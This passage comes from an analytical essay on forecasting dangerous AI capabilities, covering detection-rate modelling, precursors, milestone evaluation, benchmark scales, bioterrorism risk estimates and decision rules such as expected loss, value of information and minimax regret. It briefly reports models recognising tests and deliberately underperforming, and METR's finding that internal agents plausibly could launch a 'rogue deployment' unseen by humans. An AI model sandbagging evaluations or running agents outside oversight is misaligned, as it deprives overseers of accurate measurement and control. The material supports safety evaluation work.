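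Models may also recognise tests or underperform in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that signs of test recognition were linked to the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

### The chance of noticing in time

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how the amount and placement of testing affect the chance of catching a dangerous capability. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that testers can order their tests along it. A function r(u), the test sensitivity, gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. There are no false positives, so the estimate, which is the highest level at which a test has detected something, never exceeds the true level y. The probability that the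 tests detect nothing between a lower level x and y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from x to y

This is the Poisson probability of zero events, with distance along the danger scale in place of exposure. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the true value. The chance of having noticed that a system is past a threshold y* is 1 − e^(−k(y − y*)).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and assume that danger rises by one unit per time step. Their results match sensitivities of 2 for thorough testing and 0.5 for light testing. In two of the four cases, sensitivity drops to 0.1 once danger exceeds level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build harder tests.

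| Testing | Average lag, if anyone notices | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough at all levels | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| Light at all levels | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Thorough up to level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Light up to level 6 | 1.27 steps | about 40% |

The average lag can be misleading on its own. When the harder tests disappear, the average lag under light testing falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because many of the late detections no longer happen. If the threshold is above the level where testing thins out, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, however thorough the easier tests are.

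In June, METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, even with its hardest tasks. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of evidence from Anthropic.

Publication delay further reduces the chance of a timely warning. Suppose one unit of danger is one doubling, which takes 3.6 months, and harm becomes likely one doubling after the threshold. Thorough testing then has an 86% chance of detecting the crossing before harm becomes likely, and light testing has a 39% chance. If the public learns of a detection 47 days later, the chances of a timely public warning fall to 68% and 25%.

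Evaluators with a limited budget must decide how much to test near the current level of ability and how much to test near the threshold. In the simulations, testing only near the current level let the underestimate grow, because each round started from a figure that was already too low. Testing only at a distant threshold left evaluators unable to see a system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that evaluators who start late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

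The percentages are illustrative and do not describe a real test programme. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivities are difficult to infer from real evaluations and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers do not fall on one scale, and an AI system that deliberately underperforms would make tests less sensitive where sensitivity matters most. The advice to keep some tests well above the current level does not depend on the percentages, because in any model of this kind, detection requires a test that the system could trigger.

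*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) applies the idea to time horizons. In METR's data, the cost of running a task roughly doubles when the human time doubles. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an evaluation that keeps up with them would therefore cost ten times as much after a year, assuming the same number of tasks and the same prices. In Bova's simulations, evaluators drop the longest tasks first when money runs short. If they score models by the share of tasks solved, weighted by difficulty, they then detect the crossing late or never. METR's logistic method showed no such lag, even with large budget cuts.

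The simulation was an easy test for the logistic method because it generated its results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. The threshold was about 290 hours, far beyond the 16-hour limit above which METR distrusts its real measurements. Bova leaves for later work the question of how much the elicitation shortfall shrinks when testers have more time.

### When a score promises too much

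Test results can also overstate what someone could do with a model in practice. METR wrote in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents rarely do as well in real-world settings as on benchmarks. Training explains part of the difference. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

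In a biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 saved experts a lot of time but did not give them a workable plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the exercise, in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

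Some of this gap between tests and practice could close without a better model. The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, and better software could remove them. The failures of judgement are more persistent, since Anthropic had seen them in earlier models too.

The objection therefore adds a second correction rather than cancelling the first. The first, for delay and elicitation, estimates what the best existing model would score under good conditions. The second discounts that score for the task in question. If the discount were the factor of 33 that Naam found for OpenAI's research tasks at 80% success, it would outweigh even the 6.3-fold upward correction that assumed a better harness, and the practical horizon would be about a fifth of the published figure. For breaking into networks, where an attacker sees at once whether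 an exploit works, the discount is probably much smaller, and the upward correction could exceed it.

The size of the upward correction also depends on who could do the harm. Outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it, so forecasts of misuse should start from the best model people can obtain. Forecasts of dangers inside the developers should start from the best internal model. METR (*Progress Report*, 2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this spring and concluded that agents in use at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

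## Precursors, related measurements and expert judgement

Even after correcting for delay and elicitation, a forecaster has only a few measurements. More information can come from signals that tend to appear before a capability, from tests of other abilities, and from experts or similar past cases. Because this information describes something other than the capability itself, it is useful only if the cases are similar in the respect that matters for the forecast. For example, a forecaster can apply one ability's doubling time to another only if the two grow at similar rates, though one may be far ahead of the other.

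Suppose evaluators know that coding ability doubles every four months, and that the growth rates of two abilities can differ by up to a factor of two. They can then infer that a biological ability nobody has measured doubles every two to eight months, and further tests of coding will not narrow this range. In the earlier worked example, six direct measurements gave an interval of 2.8 to 7.2 months, so years of coding data would constrain the forecast slightly less than six measurements of the biological ability itself would.

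### Lead time and false alarms

A precursor is a measurable signal that tends to appear before a capability or harm. Its lead time is the time between the signal and the event, and a false alarm is a signal that no event follows. A precursor needs both a useful lead time and a low rate of false alarms. Flagging every model would catch every capability but produce too many false alarms to be useful, while flagging a model only once it has the capability would avoid false alarms but leave no lead time.

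Suppose 10 of every 100 models gain a dangerous ability, and a precursor appears beforehand in 90% of those models and in 20% of the others. It will appear in 9 of the 10 models that gain the ability and in 18 of the 90 that don't, so a model with the precursor has a one-in-three chance of gaining the ability. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 20%, the chance would be 83%.

To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers need cases in which the capability never arrived. They need many such cases, because finding no false alarms in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

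### Fine-tuning as a preview

Small models often score no better than chance on tasks that larger models can do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict how good a model must be before it rises above chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes weaker models rise above chance, and that more examples extend the effect to still weaker models. They described this with the curve

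E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and E is the loss at which models start to beat chance. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then extended it down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the point at which models can do the task without fine-tuning.

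On four standard benchmarks, the method used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict accurately when models with 7 and 13 billion would succeed. The better small models were then removed from the fit to test how far ahead the method works. It could still predict success at 4.3 times the training compute of the best model in the fit on general knowledge and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 1.9 times on common-sense questions and 2.3 times on grammar.

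If developers double their training compute every nine months, a factor of four in compute gives a lead time of 18 months, and a factor of two gives nine months. The real lead time could be shorter, because models also improve through better training methods. Snell and colleagues warn that their curve may not hold for models trained differently.

The tests could not measure a false-alarm rate, because larger models had already learned all four tasks. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about a task that none of the available models could do. They predicted that Meta's Llama 2 series would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (90% interval 250 to 500 billion). The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not check the forecast.

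When the concern is misuse, a fine-tuned model's success is more than a precursor, because anyone who can fine-tune the model in the same way already has the capability.

### A component that forms first

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured both lead time and false alarms. Howe trained 30 very small language models, which differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language, and tried to forecast induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that the component responsible for induction builds on a simpler one, which attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word). Howe set the alarm to go off when the simpler component reached a fixed strength.

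The alarms went off in almost exactly the same order as the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median lead time was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on the model's loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead time of only 50 steps, so it gave little advance warning.

All 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster who always guessed the midpoint would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Using the precursor, Howe predicted intervals only 300 steps wide, and these were correct for all 15 models held back for testing. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models, and the intervals were correct for all 10 models with a wider design and for 9 of the 10 trained on a different language.

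To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repeated sequences, and five had too few layers. None of them triggered the alarm.

To provoke false alarms, Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, so the simpler component is useful even if induction never develops. Howe again trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the alarm sounded for all ten. The original rule had worked only because the simpler component had no other use in the first language. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying sequences at the same moment removed all ten false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps in models that did learn induction.

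The lead time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the lead time. But across 80 runs, the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way through the training that preceded the ability. If a large model followed the same pattern and gained a dangerous ability on day 60 of its training, the alarm would sound on about day 51. That would leave about nine days, which is long enough to pause the training or arrange tests but probably too short to build a new safeguard.

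Howe does not claim the method works for frontier models. The experiments covered only small models and one ability whose mechanism researchers already understood, whereas nobody knows the mechanism behind most dangerous capabilities. Developers also train each frontier model only once and have no comparable models that lack the ability, so they cannot measure false alarms. Howe suggests training some models that cannot learn the ability.

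### Partial progress on long tasks

For tasks with many steps, evaluators can use an agent's partial progress as a precursor. In the milestone method, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, evaluators divide a task into stages, start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Evaluators would need about 10,000 complete attempts to see one success, but 100 attempts at each stage would give about ten successes per stage, enough to estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about three if the method's assumptions hold.

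Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could measure the true success rates directly. The true rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, and for seven when any correct final answer counted. In the second case, the method consistently underestimated the agents' success rates. Agents had found routes that skipped the milestones or took them in a different order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural order, so the method would probably do worse on most real tasks.

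A second method has a human expert help the agent. At each step the agent proposes several actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and the expert picks the first that seems to make progress. If that is number i on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/[i(i + 1)]. This halves the estimate at every step even when the first action is always good, so an agent that never fails a ten-step task would get an estimate of about one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and had little relation to the agents' real success rates.

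Milestones can mislead even when there is only one route. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden condition determines whether all the steps of an attack succeed or all fail. If the condition holds for 10% of targets, testing two stages separately on fresh targets gives a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the true chance of completing both stages is 10%.

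They also calculated what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every milestone test, which depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of four stages and can make 20 attempts, each at one stage. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that is about one in 10,000. If it keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere in the 20 attempts, and the probability is 1.6%.

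If an agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones, an evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts, provided that every failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests support this conclusion for only ten attempts. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after failing at the next step, so the second figure is more relevant to many break-ins. Both figures also assume that the agent has no other route to its goal and does no better in real use than in the tests. The first of these assumptions did not hold for the agents Højmark and colleagues studied.

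### Many benchmarks on one scale

When evaluators have few results on a dangerous ability, they can use results on other abilities to judge how capable a model is in general. This is difficult because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models, so few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

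score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 3, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 82%, and one a full unit above scores 95%.

The computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they took. For example, if models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A can be compared with C.

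On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues built the scale without using dates or time horizons, but it predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. Under the same formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

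A single overall capability score can't show that a model is unusually good at one thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicts, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A combined index would therefore underestimate the danger from a model whose training focused on, for example, breaking into networks.

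Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The same is often true of tests of dangerous abilities. If the estimated difficulty of such a test is too high, forecasts based on the index will put the date of success too late.

### From release date to test score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Chatbot Arena ratings, a general measure of capability based on users' votes, to forecast scores on particular tests. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, then an S-curve that converts ratings into scores on a given test. The second step can use every model with a rating and a score, so the forecast doesn't depend only on the few record-setting models.

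The method was tested by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from release dates. The intermediate step therefore helped somewhat, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

In early 2025, researchers forecast the best scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. The low forecasts assume a simple agent program, and the high ones assume the best publicly known software.

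| Test | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, human experts = 1) | 0.73 | none |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too optimistic. Xu and colleagues analysed the public leaderboard, including the records of 2025, and its two best systems solved 79.2% of the problems. If that was the top score around the turn of the year, the forecast was 8 points too high, which is within the method's typical error. The difference looks larger when measured by failures, because the systems failed on 21% of the problems and the forecast implied 13%. To test the low forecast, someone would have to run the same simple program on the newer models.

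The evidence on RE-Bench is only indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on the five RE-Bench problems in METR's suite soon after the forecast date, which fits a score of 0.73 but doesn't test it. Pimpale and colleagues were very unsure about this benchmark. Their interval for when AI would match human experts on it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The forecasts were expected to be too cautious because they were fitted mostly to models that predated reasoning models, but on SWE-bench Verified they were not. How well people used the models mattered more than most of the statistical choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems when run with a simple program and 62% with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple program and March 2026 with the best one.

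### From a test result to the risk of an attack

A developer can't tell from a forecast score how many people might be harmed. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) built a model that converts a test result into a change in risk. The model covers attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

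The model compares the present risk with the risk from a hypothetical AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a randomized trial, the system enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, a panel of experts judges that the system helps people write satisfactory attack plans. Table cells with three values give them for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The intervals are 90% intervals.

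| Step | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money for the equipment | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | the same |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| People who could do so in practice | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
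| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The third row allows for practical obstacles such as the police and the screening of DNA orders. Dividing the yearly chance of an epidemic by 20% gives an implied rate of about one release every 130 years without the AI system and one every 19 years with it.

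The estimate of a sevenfold increase is more reliable than the estimate of either risk. Several uncertain inputs, such as the chance that a release starts an epidemic, are the same in both columns, so errors in them cancel out of the ratio. But the increase depends on the assumption that AI doubles the share of capable non-specialists who try. Without that assumption, the risk with the AI system would be a little over half as high.

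A decision about safeguards depends on the number of deaths as well as the ratio, and that number is very uncertain. The figures for expected deaths are medians of very skewed distributions. If those distributions are roughly log-normal, their means are about four times as high, and a cost-benefit analysis should use the means.

Many inputs come from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. To estimate how long an attacker would keep trying, Righetti looked at terrorist plots, most of which involved bombs or guns, and checked the result against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. In one set of past plots, 5% to 25% lasted at least two years, but biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters thought only about 1% of biological attackers would persist that long. Building a bomb resembles making a virus in some ways but requires much less skill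 and patience, so the rate from past plots may not apply to biological attackers.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI system and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's. This shows that other informed people find the inputs reasonable, but nobody can check the result against actual attacks.

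### What the experts expected

The model also drew on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute published as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This fivefold increase is similar to Righetti's, but the two results are not independent because Righetti used answers from the same people.

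Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were therefore wrong by more than five years about an ability they considered a sign of greater danger.

These conditional forecasts implied that estimates of the risk would rise once people knew about o3, but in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey had different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Still, it suggests that forecasts such as "if AI can do this, the risk is five times as high" are a poor guide to what forecasters will think when the condition is met.

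The same survey showed an error in the opposite direction. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known, participants predicted how many novices would complete its three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
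|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about laboratory work. Their estimate was far too high even for people without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that one trial with few successes can't establish that forecasting skill is generally more useful than expertise.

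After learning the result, most participants expected only slow progress. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Borrowing clearly fails between the virology test and the laboratory trial. Both concern virology, but the test measures knowledge, whereas the novices in the trial also needed manual skill, time and the ability to notice their own mistakes. A forecaster using o3's test score to predict success in the laboratory would probably have greatly overestimated the benefit.

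*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to check the connection between benchmark scores and how much a model helps people before relying on it. Researchers would run trials to measure how much each of several models helps people, then fit an equation that predicts this benefit from benchmark scores. They could then estimate a new model's benefit without another trial. However, an equation with five benchmarks needs more than five trials, so one virology trial is far too few.

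The same paper suggests that a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. This threshold is low, because a harmless task that barely met it would reduce the typical prediction error by only 13% compared with predicting the average result of earlier trials.

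## Rules for acting before the uncertainty resolves

Developers and governments often have to decide before they have good evidence. Sarma and colleagues reject waiting for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events show who was right.

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can break into company networks unaided. Safeguards would cost $1 million. If the suspicion is right, break-ins will do $100 million of damage without the safeguards and $50 million with them. If it is wrong, there will be no damage either way. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right.

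### Comparing expected losses

The expected loss is 100p without safeguards and 1 + 50p with them. Safeguards are therefore worth their cost when

p > cost of acting / loss averted = 1/50 = 2%

If the suspicion has a 5% chance of being right, the expected loss is 3.5 with safeguards and 5 without, so the developer should use the safeguards even though the suspicion is probably wrong.

This rule comes from weather forecasting. According to *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021), Thompson proposed it in 1952 for protection that prevents the whole loss, and Murphy extended it in 1976 to protection that prevents only part. Howard and colleagues also asked nearly 500 firms around Dallas how they would respond to tornado warnings. About 80% would take costly action after an ordinary yes-or-no warning, compared with 19% if told the probability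 was 25% and 51% if told it was 50%. Since about 70% of tornado warnings are false alarms, many firms seem to treat an ordinary warning as far more certain than it is. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" may lead users to make the same mistake. Users with different costs also need different probability thresholds for acting, which a single verdict can't provide.

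Statistical significance plays no part in the rule. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers an innovation that costs C = $10,000 to adopt. The benefit has a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation σ of $100,000, and a study estimates it with standard error s. The expected benefit exceeds the cost when

estimate > C × [1 + (s/σ)²]

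With a standard error of $10,000, the estimate has to exceed $10,100. With a standard error of $100,000, it has to exceed $20,000, whereas the usual significance test would require $196,000. The extra noise pulls the estimate further towards the prior, but this only about doubles the threshold. Likewise, for the developer whose incidents rose from one a quarter to four, the p-value of 0.19 doesn't show whether the probability of danger is above 2%.

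The probability threshold for adding safeguards depends on whose losses count. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage and customers bear the rest, the developer's threshold is 20% rather than 2%. Between those values, safeguards are worthwhile for society but not for the company paying for them.

A more fundamental objection is that the rule minimises the average loss, but a single catastrophe may be too large to average out. Stephenson (2025), *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example in which a hazard occurs on one day in 30, protection costs a tenth of the damage, and the forecasts are moderately good. Accepting false alarms on 8% of safe days minimises the average monthly loss. This produces about three warnings a month and catches 47% of events. Minimising losses in unusually bad months instead requires accepting false alarms on 23%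 of safe days, which produces about seven warnings a month and catches 75% of events. The two aims diverge further as events become rarer. For very rare events, a warning system usually lowers the average loss only if it warns much less often than the events happen, so it misses most of them.

### Waiting for more data

Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, separate the decision about what to do now from the decision about whether to collect more evidence, though people often merge the two. They argue that the first decision should be based on expected utility, and that the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty is to work out the value of collecting more evidence.

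The expected value of perfect information is the upper limit on that worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines it as the expected result of deciding with full knowledge minus the expected result of the best decision under current knowledge. In the worked case with p = 5%, a developer who knew the truth would adopt safeguards only if the danger was real. The expected loss would be 0.05 × 51, or 2.55, compared with 3.5 for acting now. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.95 units, which is the 95% chance that safeguards are unnecessary multiplied by the 1 unit lost by adopting them.

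Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* calculated what health authorities would gain by learning more before adding intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients. Without prior knowledge of how severe the outbreak would be, the value ranged from zero to 65 beds, depending on how much adding beds would harm other patients. If it did them no harm, the authorities had no reason to study the outbreak first.

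These figures assume that the information arrives at once. Suppose instead that the damage the safeguards can't prevent, 50 units if they start now, doubles whenever the ability doubles. After a wait of w doublings, it is 50 × 2^w. Waiting for a perfect and free test is better than acting now only if

p × (1 + 50 × 2^w) < 1 + 50p

which gives

w < log₂[1 + (1 − p)/(50p)]

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time the developer can justify waiting for confirmation falls as its suspicion grows, from 3.5 months at p = 2% to 1.7 months at 5% and 12 days at 20%. Real tests are imperfect and take resources, so the true limits are shorter.

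Delay can reverse the ranking of two tests. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical ways of testing a chemical for toxicity. The quick test takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 10,000. The thorough one takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows it to a factor of 100. For a regulator who starts with very little knowledge and must be confident that a risk is too high before acting, the quick test would be worth $31.4 billion and the thorough one $36.7 billion if the results were immediate. After subtracting the cost of delay, the quick test is worth $28.9 billion and the thorough one $23.1 billion.

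The thorough test kept its lead in some scenarios where the regulator already knew more. For a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and can act on weak evidence, the thorough test had negative value in the first scenario, because people would have been exposed for longer than the better information justified. The US Environmental Protection Agency then used the framework to compare a five-day animal study with a two-year rodent test (EPA, 2023). Under the assumptions considered, the agency most often preferred the assessment based on the five-day study. The agency was evaluating its own new product, so this is weaker support than an outside comparison would be.

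Waiting is sometimes right even during an outbreak. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a livestock disease spreading from one farm through a population of 1,000, with each infected farm infecting 1.5 others on average. The authorities could vaccinate only once, and vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it. The average cost was lowest when they waited 40 days. About two thirds of such outbreaks die out without intervention, and in the others the delay helped the authorities judge how many farms to vaccinate. Learning alone justified some delay, since the best time to vaccinate was still day 28 among outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days.

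That result depends on protection being expensive. It assumes vaccination that costs 80% of the loss, and may not apply to safeguards that cost 1% of it. A dangerous ability is also unlikely to die out by itself, as some outbreaks do. Thompson and colleagues also assumed that the authorities saw every infection, and they note that early control is better when uncertainty shrinks slowly. Uncertainty about AI often shrinks slowly, since a year may bring only a few new models.

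### Choices that nobody can undo

A developer that withholds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can still publish them later, but once they are published it can't recall the copies. This asymmetry gives waiting an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to a paper by Henry from the same year.

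The OECD's example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Keeping it for now and later learning that it is valuable yields 320 if the owner preserves it and 140 if the owner clears it. If it turns out to have little value, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once would yield 200. A promise to preserve it for ever is worth 190 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would clear it. But an owner who waits can preserve the forest in one case and clear it in the other, for an average of 230. The general formula is

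quasi-option value = expected value of waiting − expected value of the best immediate commitment

which is 30 here.

In the worked case, suppose the developer can't recover any of the cost of safeguards, and a decisive test will take one month. With p = 5%, waiting has an expected loss of 3.08, compared with 3.5 for acting now, so the option to wait is worth 0.42 units. If the test takes two months, the expected loss from waiting rises to 3.72 and the option is worthless. Immediate perfect information would be worth 0.95, more than the option to wait in either case. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) proves that the option value can never exceed the value of information when the choice is all or nothing, though some of the paper's conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose any level in between.

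Acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects, so irreversibility doesn't always favour caution. The OECD notes that a government can't recover what it spends on cutting emissions or reverse global warming. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes how sunk policy costs favour a later and weaker policy, while lasting damage favours an earlier and stronger one. Similarly, an AI developer that closes a research programme may lose the staff for good, but deaths from an attack are also irreversible.

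The economist Charles Sims writes that the effect of sunk costs is often the larger of the two, then re-examines that result for damage with a tipping point that policy can still avoid. Many feared AI harms, such as the theft of a dangerous model, resemble a tipping point more than a gradual build-up of pollution, so results from ordinary pollution models may not apply to them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the basic principle holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

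### When nobody trusts a probability

Unlike the rules so far, minimax regret does not need even a rough value for p. Regret is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the action that would have been best in hindsight. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 51 | 1 | 1 |
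| No safeguards | 100 | 0 | 49 |

Under minimax regret, the developer should install the safeguards because they cost less than 25 units. The expected-loss rule gives the same threshold when p is 50%. With two actions and two outcomes, minimax regret therefore amounts to treating the danger as 50% likely, which is a strong assumption for a rule meant to work without probabilities.

The answer also depends on which outcomes appear in the table, so anyone who can add scenarios can control it. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which the safeguards keep the model from the people who defend networks, causing 60 units of damage. The largest regret from acting rises to 61, with the extra unit coming from the safeguards themselves. Someone following the rule would now reject the safeguards, even if the new scenario is extremely unlikely.

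The precautionary principle is an older response to the same difficulty. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The strong version, in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Both regulating and doing nothing create risks, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk forbids every option. He thinks it seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains, and vivid dangers more than familiar ones.

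The objection works against a precautionary principle that covers all risks, but not against the Rio version, which only rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. A strong version can also avoid the objection if it applies only to irreversible catastrophes, and only when the precaution does not carry a comparable risk. The precaution's ordinary drawbacks would then not be enough to block it.

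*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. The narrow principle favours signing if these are the only consequences. But if a partial halt lets less careful developers take the lead, extinction is a possible result of both choices, and the principle no longer favours either. Governments then have to judge at least which choice makes extinction more likely.

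### Deciding as the data arrive

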